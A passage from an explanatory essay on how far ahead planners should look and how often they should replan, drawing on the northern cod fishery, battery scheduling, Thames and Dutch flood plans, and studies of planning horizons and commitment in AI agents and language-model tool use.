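Small steps deserve more of the blame after January 1989, because the government knew about the error and corrected only part of it. Boats caught 622,000 tonnes from 1989 to 1991. At 125,000 tonnes a year, they would have caught 375,000 and left another 247,000 tonnes in the sea, more than twice the spawning stock of 1992. Some of those fish would have died anyway, and many were too young to spawn, but the difference is large. Ministers also chose small cuts because they gave more weight to that year's jobs than to later catches, a reason that had little to do with uncertainty.

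Even the better data led to forecasts that were too optimistic. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, written shortly before the collapse, predicted that the stock would grow if quotas stayed near 200,000 tonnes. In 1989 scientists advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes, two and a half times the one suggested in June 1992, so following their advice might have made the collapse less severe without preventing it.

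The sea also changed. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the natural death rate of adult cod rose from below 0.4 to about 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, during a spell of extreme cold and after the collapse of capelin, their main prey. At a rate of 2.5, only 8% of fish survive a year even without fishing. Scientists infer natural deaths from fish that go missing, so unrecorded catches may account for some of the rise, although the model allows for them. A shortage of young fish is a less likely cause of the cod collapse. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found no drop in the number of young cod joining the stocks before the Canadian collapses, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

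### The fishery since it reopened

The moratorium was planned for two years but lasted until 2024. The spawning stock had changed little since 2016, but a revised assessment with a new limit for judging whether the stock was in danger allowed the fishery to reopen. The stock then grew, and by early 2026 the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, in the official "healthy zone".

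Pauly's warning applies here, though the cause is different. Scientists have lowered the reference points because they now think the stock is less productive. According to the assessment itself, the stock's apparent health has improved more than the quantity of fish justifies. Emery estimated the spawning stock of the early 1960s at 1.6 million tonnes, about three times the present estimate, although the two figures come from different methods.

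The commercial quota has risen quickly, from 18,000 tonnes to 38,000 (Government of Canada, *Northern Cod reopening of commercial fishery (2J3KL)*) and then to 59,000 in June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the total harvest is 12% of the stock, below the 16% that managers aimed for in the 1980s. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, is worried about the stock's long-term future.

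The tagging data still conflict with the catch records. Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected, which would imply lighter fishing than the catch records do. Scientists have left out the tagging data since 2020 until they can explain the mismatch. They project a 36% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if total removals stay at about 43,000 tonnes a year, 44% at 64,000 and 53% at 86,000. The chance of falling back into the "critical zone" by 2029 is 3%, 5% and 8% at those same levels.

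## How short commitments are combined with long-range forecasts

Officials can revise their decisions often and still look far ahead. Amitai Etzioni proposed one way to do this, *mixed scanning*, in 1967. He imagined a weather service with satellites. Photographing the whole sky in detail would give the forecasters too many pictures to study, but if they photographed only the places where storms had formed before, they would miss storms elsewhere. He proposed using two cameras, one that covers the whole sky roughly and one that zooms in on anything suspicious in the rough pictures. The forecasters would still miss trouble that shows up only in fine detail, but they would catch the obvious cases in unfamiliar places.

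In government, the broad survey leads to a few *fundamental decisions* that set a direction, and small decisions work out the details. For example, American defence spending rose from about 5% of national output to about 10% when the country entered the Korean War, and it stayed near that level for the rest of the 1950s. Officials made the later yearly changes, which look like muddling through, within the limits of that one large decision.

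Etzioni expected officials to shift their effort between the survey and the details as circumstances changed, but he gave no formula for how far ahead the survey should extend. Control engineers have studied that question more precisely.

### Planning many steps and carrying out one

*Receding-horizon planning* means planning many steps ahead, carrying out only the first, and then planning again from the observed result. Engineers usually call it model predictive control. Its origins lie in a method for controlling industrial processes that Richalet and colleagues published in the late 1970s, according to de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty*. A planner with a look-ahead of H steps repeats this loop:

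1. Observe the present state of the system.
2. Use a model to predict where different sequences of H actions would lead.
3. Find the sequence with the highest total value.
4. Carry out its first action only.
5. Go back to step 1.

The planner looks H steps ahead but commits to only one step. The planner works out the later actions to choose the first one well, and is free to drop the later ones.

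The length of the look-ahead can change the best catch this year, as the fishing ground from the previous section shows. If the manager leaves N units of fish in the water, the stock grows by 0.4N(1 − N/100) units before the next season. The stock is now 80, and the manager wants the largest total catch within the look-ahead. If the look-ahead is one year, the best plan is to catch all 80. If it is two years, the manager should catch 30 now, let the remaining 50 grow to 60, and catch all 60 next year, for a total of 90.

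The two-year plan would wipe out the fish if the manager carried it out in full. But next year the manager makes a new two-year plan, starting with a stock of 60. The best choice that year is to catch 10 and leave 50, and the same is true every year after that. Each plan calls for catching all the remaining fish in its second year, but the manager replaces the plan before then. The yearly catch of 10 is also the most that the stock can sustain.

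A two-year plan is long enough here because fish left in the water add to the catch within a year. If young fish took five years to reach a size worth catching, a two-year plan would give the manager no reason to leave them.

### What lies beyond the last predicted step

A planner can make up for a short look-ahead by adding a *terminal value*, an estimate of what everything after the last predicted step will be worth. The planner then chooses actions to maximise

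r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less the planner values each later step. V(s_H) is the terminal value of s_H, the state after H steps. The fishery manager in the example used γ = 1 and set V to zero, which gave fish no value after the last year of the plan.

Now suppose the manager looks only one year ahead but values each unit of next year's stock at v, where a unit caught today is worth 1. The results depend heavily on v.

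| Value of each unit of next year's stock | Stock left after fishing | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 75 | 7.5 |

A fishery manager who predicts one year ahead does as well as one who predicts a hundred years ahead, provided they use the right terminal value, which is the value assigned to the fish left at the end of the forecast. If this value is 30% too low, the manager catches all the fish, and if it is too high, the manager leaves fish that could have been caught every year without harm.

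A longer look-ahead makes a poor terminal value less harmful. With v at 0.7 and a look-ahead of two years, the manager again leaves 50 units this year. When γ is below 1, errors in V also affect the total less as the look-ahead gets longer. If γ is 0.95, an error of 100 in V changes the total by 60 when the look-ahead is ten steps and by 8 when it is fifty.

Planners can learn the terminal value from experience. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that must steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. Two routes look equally good within its look-ahead, but the one on the right later leads to a puddle that would lower the program's score. The program takes the left route because it adds a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its last predicted step, which reflects the puddle. Such an estimate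 may be badly wrong about hazards that were absent from training.

Simple rules about how a plan must end can also be expensive. Battery operators often plan one day at a time and require the battery to end the day with as much charge as it started with, so that the plan doesn't drain it every evening. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, tested this rule on three months of Danish electricity prices. For a large battery that took about two days to fill, the rule reduced profit by 36% compared with planning sufficiently far ahead. For a similar battery that leaked 1% of its charge every hour, the rule turned a profit of €41 into a loss of €11 because it kept the battery half full when it should have been nearly empty.

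### How much look-ahead is enough

A look-ahead is long enough if nothing that happens later could change the best first action. Researchers call this length a *forecast horizon*. Walters and Hilborn checked this roughly for salmon and found that looking more than about 20 generations ahead did not change their answer.

Prat and colleagues devised an exact test of whether a battery operator has looked far enough ahead. The operator plans twice over the same period, once assuming the battery must end as empty as possible and once assuming it must end as full as possible. If both plans leave the same charge at the end of the first day, prices after the planning period cannot affect what the operator should do on that first day. If the charges differ, the operator may need to look further ahead.

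For a battery that took 12 hours to charge and 9 to discharge, the shortest sufficient look-ahead on one January day in 2024 was 88 hours. Putting the same later prices in different orders changed this to between 36 and 91 hours. The longest that Prat and colleagues found for any battery was 410 hours, or about 17 days. Operators often use 48 hours, usually without giving a reason.

Looking less far ahead than the forecast horizon may cost very little, however. Limiting the look-ahead to two days reduced the fast battery's profit by only 0.1%, although being sure of the best action often required a longer one. The same limit reduced profit by 10% for the slow battery and 49% for the leaking one. With a five-day look-ahead, none of the batteries lost more than 0.2%.

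Sometimes no forecast horizon exists. Suppose a battery returns 81% of the energy put into it, today's price is €100, and all later prices in the forecast are above €81 and below €100. Selling the stored energy now and buying it back later pays only if the price falls to €81 or less. Holding it pays only if the price rises to €100 or more. Neither happens within the forecast, so the best choice today depends on prices after the forecast ends, however long it is.

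These results assume that the forecast is correct for the whole period it covers. In that case, looking further ahead can waste effort but does not make the decision worse. It can make the decision worse when forecasts are unreliable. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated batteries whose forecasts became less accurate with distance. For one slow battery, the most profitable look-ahead was 35 hours when the forecasts were nearly perfect and 4 hours when the errors were a hundred times larger. They used only two weeks of artificial prices, and some long look-aheads earned barely more than much shorter ones. Their planner also treated every forecast as certain, and one that gave less weight to distant forecasts might have lost less by looking further. Experiments on AI agents raise the same problem.

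### Measures with a sell-by date

Unlike a battery operator, who can change course every day, a city cannot replan a flood barrier every year, because a barrier takes decades to design and build. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the sea level in 2100 either. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) proposed a method for such decisions, in which planners carry out a few actions now and prepare several routes for later.

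Planners using this method reverse the usual order of analysis by first asking how much change each measure can withstand, then using scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur. Haasnoot and colleagues call the point at which a measure stops meeting its target an *adaptation tipping point*, and the date when this happens the measure's "sell-by date". Unlike a threshold, a tipping point doesn't require an abrupt change in the system. A sea wall reaches its tipping point when the yearly flood risk rises above the legal limit, even if no flood has happened.

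The date need only be roughly right, for example that a measure will probably last 50 years, at least 40 and at most 60. Planners draw the measures as lines on a chart that resembles a metro map, with stations where the government can switch from one measure to another. In one illustration, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D work for a century in every scenario, while measure B lasts about five years. Measure C also lasts a century, except in one scenario where the government must switch to another measure. Planners add a scorecard of costs and side effects to the map, since a government might reasonably prefer a cheap measure that it may have to replace to an expensive one without that risk.

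Planners choose a few preferred routes, and the government takes only the actions it needs now, including any that keep later routes open. It also chooses *signposts*, which are things to monitor, and a trigger level for each.

The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. Suppose a sea wall can cope with a 50 cm rise in sea level and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, work must start when it has risen 25 cm. At 0.5 cm a year, work can wait until it has risen 37.5 cm. A trigger at 25 cm is safe at either rate, but at the slower rate the new wall is ready 25 years early. A trigger at 37.5 cm avoids this, but at the faster rate the new wall is 12.5 years late. Planners can do better by monitoring how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

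Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about 10 more. After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea, which would require higher dikes but store more water, or hold the lake at its present level with very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out plans to store more water by raising the lake, and the map shows this kind of lock-in before the government pays for the pumps.

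The study by Haasnoot and colleagues was more an illustration than a test. They simplified the problem heavily, took many of the sell-by dates from expert judgement and early modelling, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate.

### Flood plans for London and the Netherlands

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London that close against high tides and storm surges. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, runs it as part of a wider plan for the estuary that the government approved in 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The plan covers 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property.

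The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the number of people and buildings at risk, and the condition of the flood defences. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. It has kept to that timetable so far, with reviews in 2016 and 2021 and a full update in 2023. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page (2023) lists a summary of the 15-year review as added in August 2026.

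The 2021 review found that the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The planners did not have to start again, because this was well within the range they had allowed for. Instead, they changed the dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

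| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide how to replace the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Options for replacing it | All open | All open |

The two deadlines are connected. As the sea rises, operators have to close the barrier more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let them leave the gates open on more high tides, which would extend the barrier's useful life.

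The agency had expected the barrier to last until 2070. But according to a Financial Times report relayed by Greenwich Wire (2026), senior officials have told ministers that it may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because the gates are closing more often than expected. The same report gives a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers.

If the officials are right that a replacement will be due in 2050–2060 rather than 2070, the decision date of 2040 looks late. It would leave only 10 to 20 years before the replacement is due, instead of 30. Keeping the full 30 years would mean deciding by 2030 at the latest. London took 29 years to get from the 1953 flood that prompted the present barrier to working gates in 1982.

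The barrier's history also shows that choosing a good trigger is hard. Operators have closed it more than 220 times, about five times a year on average, but 50 of those closures came in 2013–14, according to the news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Officials expect 50 a year by 2035. A trigger of 50 closures in one year would have been reached two decades early because of one stormy winter. A ten-year average would be steadier but slower to show a real increase.

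The Dutch Delta Programme applies similar ideas to a whole country. In 2007 the Netherlands set up a commission on preventing future flood disasters, and its advice led to a Delta Act and the programme. The programme's first chair described the aim as keeping options open and avoiding lock-in. In the scenarios that Haasnoot and colleagues used, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million. The programme reviews its main strategies every six years. The first review, in 2020, kept most of them and adjusted some details. In 2023 the Dutch weather institute, KNMI, raised the top of its range for sea level rise by 2100 to about 1.2 metres.

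### Paying for the long view and acting on it

The London plan has passed an early test. The agency kept monitoring, and when the forecasts changed, planners moved the deadlines without having to abandon the plan. This is more than many adaptive management programmes have achieved. But moving a deadline is easy, and the plan has not yet required a government to choose a new barrier and pay for it, so nobody knows whether it will work at that stage.

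Better evidence will take a long time to gather. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works, and neither can decades of watching a single plan unless a rival plan runs alongside it. London has only one estuary and one plan, so it offers no such comparison. Researchers can compare planning methods in simulations, but those leave out budget fights and elections.

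The method also needs more knowledge than Lindblom's, though far less than a master plan. Planners need a rough idea of how high the sea could rise, how long each measure will last and how long its replacement will take to build, but they do not have to predict the sea level in 2100. The Thames planners allowed generously for sea-level rise, but the recent trouble came from wear on the barrier, which a model of sea level alone would miss.

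Somebody must pay for decades of monitoring, including long periods when the results call for no action, and somebody must carry out the work when it is needed. The Environment Agency carries out the Thames plan with partners, so meeting the deadlines also depends on them.

Obeying the triggers may be the hardest part, because a government can have both good and bad reasons to delay. At an interest rate of 3%, putting off a £20 billion barrier by ten years reduces its cost in today's money by about a quarter, but waiting is dangerous unless the old barrier remains safe. The plan's objectives allow both the preferred option and the timeline to change as conditions do, so a government that only wanted to avoid the expense could present a postponement as adaptation. The agency could make this harder by publishing in advance which measurements would justify a later date, and having someone outside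 the government check them.

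## How far ahead an AI agent should plan with a poor model

Looking further ahead can make a decision worse when forecasts are unreliable, as the battery simulations showed. AI agents that plan with learned world models face the same problem.

Suppose each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A forecast of n steps is then entirely right with probability 0.95^n. The table compares this with a model that gets 99% of its steps right.

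| Steps predicted | 95% right per step | 99% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The less accurate model's forecast is more likely to be wrong than right beyond 13 steps, and the better model's beyond 68.

In practice, a model's errors are seldom independent. If it represents a locked door as open, it will be wrong about every step that depends on the door. In the extreme case, where a forecast is either entirely right or entirely wrong, a 20-step forecast with 95% accuracy per step would be entirely right 95% of the time. An agent can also choose well using a forecast that is partly wrong. If it replans after every step, it uses the forecast only to pick the next action, so an error at step 15 matters only if it changes that choice.

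### Planning with a shorter horizon than the one that counts

An agent with a poor model can sometimes do better by giving less weight to the future when it plans, even if its users still care about the future just as much. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained why this happens when the agent learns its model from too little data. They credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with an earlier version of the idea, for models that are inaccurate because they simplify the problem.

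The agent in the analysis estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It then finds the *policy*, a rule giving an action for every state, that would be best if those estimates were exact. While planning, it multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is its discount factor. Its users judge the results with a larger discount factor, γ_eval. A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means about 10 steps and 0.99 about 100.

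If rewards are known and never negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ R_max·(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

- The *loss* is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment, judged with γ_eval from the starting state where the gap is largest.
- R_max is the largest reward available in one step.
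- |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.
- n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state.
- |Π| is the number of policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases.

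The trade-off is easier to see in terms of horizons. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), let H_eval be 1/(1 − γ_eval), and write ε for the square root. The bound becomes R_max × (H_eval − H + 2εH²). Each extra step of horizon reduces the first loss by R_max, while the second loss grows with the square of the horizon. If R_max is 1, H_eval is 100 and ε is 0.025, the bound is about 99 for a horizon of 1, 95 for a horizon of 10, and 500 for a horizon of 100. If ε stays fixed as H changes, the best horizon is 1/(4ε), which is 10 here. Four times as much data would halve ε and double the best horizon to 20.

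Model error does so much damage because the agent looks for the policy with the best predicted result, and so tends to choose one whose result the model overestimates. Suppose an agent chooses among policies that are all really worth 10, and its estimates have a standard error of 2. The higher of two estimates will average about 11, and the highest of a hundred about 15. A longer horizon increases the number of policies that could be best, which gives the agent more chances to choose an overestimated one. When the discount factor γ is zero, only one policy can be best (unless rewards tie), because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best once γ is close enough to 1.

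### Testing the bound

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. The agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. The researchers varied the valuation horizon the agent used in planning and judged every policy with a γ_eval of 0.99. The agent could respond to each new state, so its commitment period stayed at one step. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, and rose with the amount of data.

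The bound explains this pattern but is too loose for choosing a horizon. No policy in these problems can lose more than 100, so a bound of 95 rules out very little. Even with 50 runs, which give about 25 observations of each action in each state, the formula gives a γ of zero. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation, in which the agent plans using part of its data and checks the policy against the rest. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

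The random problems also favour short horizons. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so the agent can usually get from any state to any other within a few steps, and the effects of a mistake soon wear off. A mistake in a fishery would have lasting effects, because a manager who gives no weight to next year's fish will catch them all. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines which features of a problem limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Some concern only the rewards, and others only how actions change the state.

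Designers can also keep an agent from relying too much on its model without shortening its horizon. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the main result, then kept the full horizon and made the agent plan as though it would sometimes act at random. This makes the agent less likely to choose a plan that works only if everything goes exactly as predicted. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model improved. This method is useful for tasks with delayed harm because the agent can allow for errors in its model without giving less weight to the future.

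Later work varies the planning horizon with what the agent knows. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned. Their analysis supports lengthening the horizon as the agent completes more tasks, even if it gets little data on each one. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how quickly its errors build up from each state and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. It could, for example, plan further ahead in a familiar corridor than in a crowded room. This approach learned good policies faster than the methods it was compared with.

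### Changing only the look-ahead

*HaM-World* (2026) tests look-ahead more directly. It describes a learned world model for controlling simulated machines, such as an arm that reaches for a target. The agent plans a set number of steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again. It also uses a learned estimate of the value of what follows the last planned step, so it considers the long term even when it plans only a few steps ahead. After training the model with a look-ahead of 6 steps, the researchers changed only the look-ahead. The table shows the agent's scores, where higher is better.

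| Task | 6 steps | Best look-ahead | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Make a two-legged "cheetah" run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Looking 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as looking 6 ahead and lowered the score on three of the four tasks. In the finger task, the squared prediction error was 16 times as large at 20 steps as at 3, and the score fell by 86%.

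Model error may not explain the whole drop. The agent considered the same number of candidate plans at every look-ahead, although a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a 6-step plan. Jiang and colleagues had found that limited search alone can favour a short look-ahead. In one of their tests with an accurate simulator, the agent could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each action. A moderate look-ahead did best each time, and the best look-ahead got longer as the agent sampled more futures. The model in *HaM-World* had also learned from actions chosen with a 6-step look-ahead, which may have given 6 steps an advantage.

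An agent that replans often can do well with quite inaccurate predictions. If every candidate plan's predicted score is within a certain amount of its true score, the plan the agent chooses is at most twice that amount worse than the best candidate. In one test, two world models chose from the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. The *HaM-World* model picked the best plan 33% of the time and an earlier model, TD-MPC2, picked it 15% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

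### Accurate predictions and poor plans

A model's one-step prediction error can be a badly misleading guide to how far ahead it can plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found one such case while trying to reproduce published results for LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. In the test, a dot must move through two rooms joined by a door to reach a goal. Singh compared three trained versions of the model. The table gives each version's one-step error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. A near goal is 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, and a far goal is 100.

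| One-step error | Near goals reached (50 steps allowed) | Far goals reached (50 steps allowed) | Far goals reached (150 steps allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Agents whose models made better one-step predictions did better at reaching near goals, but the agent with the least accurate model was by far the best at reaching far ones. Given 50 steps, agents with the two more accurate models finished further from far goals on average than an agent moving at random, because they tended to overshoot. Extra time helped the agent with the least accurate model a great deal and the others very little.

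Singh's result shows that one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a model for a long task. Boettiger's fishery manager made this kind of mistake by trusting the model with the better forecasts, which led to worse catches. Singh's result does not show that an agent with a bad model should plan further ahead, because Singh varied the distance to the goal and the time allowed but kept the agent's look-ahead and commitment period the same.

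The reason for the overshooting is unknown. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the agent too confident that large movements are best, but did not test this. The least accurate model also used one image at a time while the others used three, which could explain the difference. Each figure comes from 50 attempts with a single training run. Another reason for caution is that one version of the model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room, but this gap disappeared in a later version.

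### Look-ahead in language-model agents

Many current agents use a large language model to choose actions, often reasoning one step at a time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning makes these agents short-sighted even when they know exactly what each action will do. Their agents answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts linking people, places and things. The agents could see where every link led, so the experiment tested look-ahead with an accurate model.

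The simplest agent followed whichever link looked best at each step. A second used *beam search*, which keeps several promising paths but still scores them step by step. A third simulated short paths before choosing. The fourth used the researchers' own method, FLARE, which simulates paths three steps long, has a language model compare them, and uses the comparison to reconsider the first step. It then takes that step and plans again. The table shows the average percentage of questions each agent answered correctly on three question sets.

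| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Short look-ahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

The researchers also set traps, first steps that looked attractive but led to poor results. The one-step agent chose the trap 56% of the time and FLARE 18%. Beam search did worst, at 72%, because considering more paths does not help if the agent scores them all by how they look now. After a first mistake, the one-step agent still reached the right answer 5% of the time and FLARE 30%.

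So looking three steps ahead can help a lot when the model is good. The experiment cannot show whether it would help an agent that is often wrong about where a link leads.

Wang and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons that come close to isolating the effect of how long an agent follows a plan before replanning. On simulated household tasks, an agent that searched ahead and then carried out its whole plan succeeded 73.5% of the time, while FLARE, which also searched ahead but replanned after every step, succeeded 77.8%. This gap of about four points is weak evidence for replanning, because the two programs may differ in other ways. An agent trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, scored 77.4% while committing to full plans.

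### Why full plans can match step-by-step planning

Language-model agents often use *tool calling*, sending requests to other programs such as databases and search engines. They usually make one call, read the result and then decide on the next. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared this with writing out every call in advance and replanning only if one failed. The two methods differed both in how far ahead the agent planned and in how long it kept to a plan before reconsidering, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

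They tested four language models on about 3,000 questions that required several calls. The table shows two typical results, then one that strongly favoured full plans and one that strongly favoured single steps. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, and users usually pay for each one.

| Questions and model | Correct, full plan | Correct, one call at a time | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, one call at a time |
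|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| WebQSP, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 72.9% | 7,092 | 22,391 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Agents that made a full plan did about as well in most cases as agents that planned one call at a time, and usually used a quarter to a half as many input tokens. Longer chains of calls were harder for both kinds of agent, and planning one call at a time generally gave no extra advantage on them.

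One of the paper's examples helps explain why. To find out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, an agent must look up Google's headcount, find Instagram's parent, look up that company's headcount and compare the two. The agent can plan all of this before it knows who owns Instagram, because the steps are the same whoever the owner is. The database also stays the same while the agent works, and a failed lookup does no damage.

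When a call fails, the agent with a full plan sees everything that has happened so far, just as the step-by-step agent does. The failure acts as a trigger, like those in London's flood plan, so what counts as a failure matters. A search that returns nothing will prompt a new plan, but one that returns the wrong company may not.

Frequent revision also had a drawback, since an agent that reconsiders only its next step can keep making the same small mistake. Gemini-3-Flash, planning one call at a time, repeated an identical call on 29% of the GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when it wrote full plans. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable on HotpotQA, the figures rose to 67% and 14%. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan encourages the model to try a different approach.

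Qwen3's result on HotpotQA is the main exception. Those questions require searching ordinary text, where it is harder to predict what a search will find. The other three models showed much smaller differences on the same questions, two of them in favour of full plans, so the type of question cannot fully explain Qwen3's result.

### Planning through rooms the agent has not seen

Frequent revision should help more when the agent doesn't know the facts that its plan depends on. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested this with agents that had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned a full route to the coin and replanned when a move failed. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as their observations allowed, for example into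 the next unexplored room. The two types of agent again differed in both look-ahead and commitment period.

Conservative and aggressive agents were about equally likely to find the coin. The conservative agents made far fewer failed moves, while the aggressive ones called the language model less often. Aggressive planning saved few calls without information about the layout, but it saved about 40% when the researchers supplied statistics such as how often one room lay east of another.

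That saving partly reflects better information, because only the aggressive agents received the statistics. The statistics were also perfectly accurate, because the researchers had calculated them from the test buildings. With out-of-date statistics, the aggressive agents would probably have lost much of their advantage. The agents that wrote formal descriptions of the building for a separate planning program tended to treat likely connections as certain. A route that depends on three independent connections, each of which exists 86% of the time, will work only 64% of the time.

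Starting with aggressive plans and switching to conservative ones after a set number of failures often worked well. For agents that planned their moves directly, this reduced failed moves while keeping the number of calls close to that of a fully aggressive agent.

Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when the agent has reliable information and failures are easy to fix, as when it can undo a wrong click on a website. They recommend short ones when failures do serious harm or are irreversible, as in automated laboratory work. The advice is sensible, but the experiment could not test the recommendation for short commitments, because an agent whose move failed stayed where it was and lost only the attempt.

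A rough calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose replanning costs c each time. At each step there is a small chance, q, of a surprise that makes the rest of the plan useless, and each step that the agent carries out after the surprise costs w. If the agent replans every k steps, its average cost per step is about

c/k + qw(k − 1)/2

and the best commitment period is about √(2c/(qw)) steps. If c and w are both 1 and q is 5%, the agent should replan about every 6 steps. If surprises are a tenth as common, as they might be in a stable database, it can wait about 20 steps. If q is 5% but each wasted step costs 40, it should replan after every step. An agent that notices some surprises at once can wait longer, because only the unnoticed ones count towards q.

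The formula covers only the damage from steps taken after a surprise. If a single action could ruin a laboratory sample, the agent has to foresee the harm before acting, even with a poor model.

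## Undoing errors and covering neglected consequences in AI agents

Popper and Lindblom recommended small steps because they expected people to correct mistakes afterwards. Correction requires that someone can still undo the step and that someone attends to the consequences the decision-maker ignored. AI agents' actions are only partly reversible, and the consequences they ignore will get attention only if people arrange for it.

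### What an agent can take back

Suppose an agent is organising a conference. It has searched for venues, drafted a list of talks, paid a deposit on a hall and emailed the speakers when its user changes the date. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide what the agent must now revise into two parts. Its *epistemic state* is everything it has read and concluded, which the software can always restore to an earlier point by deleting the later part of the agent's record. The *world state* is what the agent has changed outside itself, such as by sending the emails, and deleting the record does not undo those changes.

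They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing and need no undoing.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but the agent can make up for them, for example by sending a correction or cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions include settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

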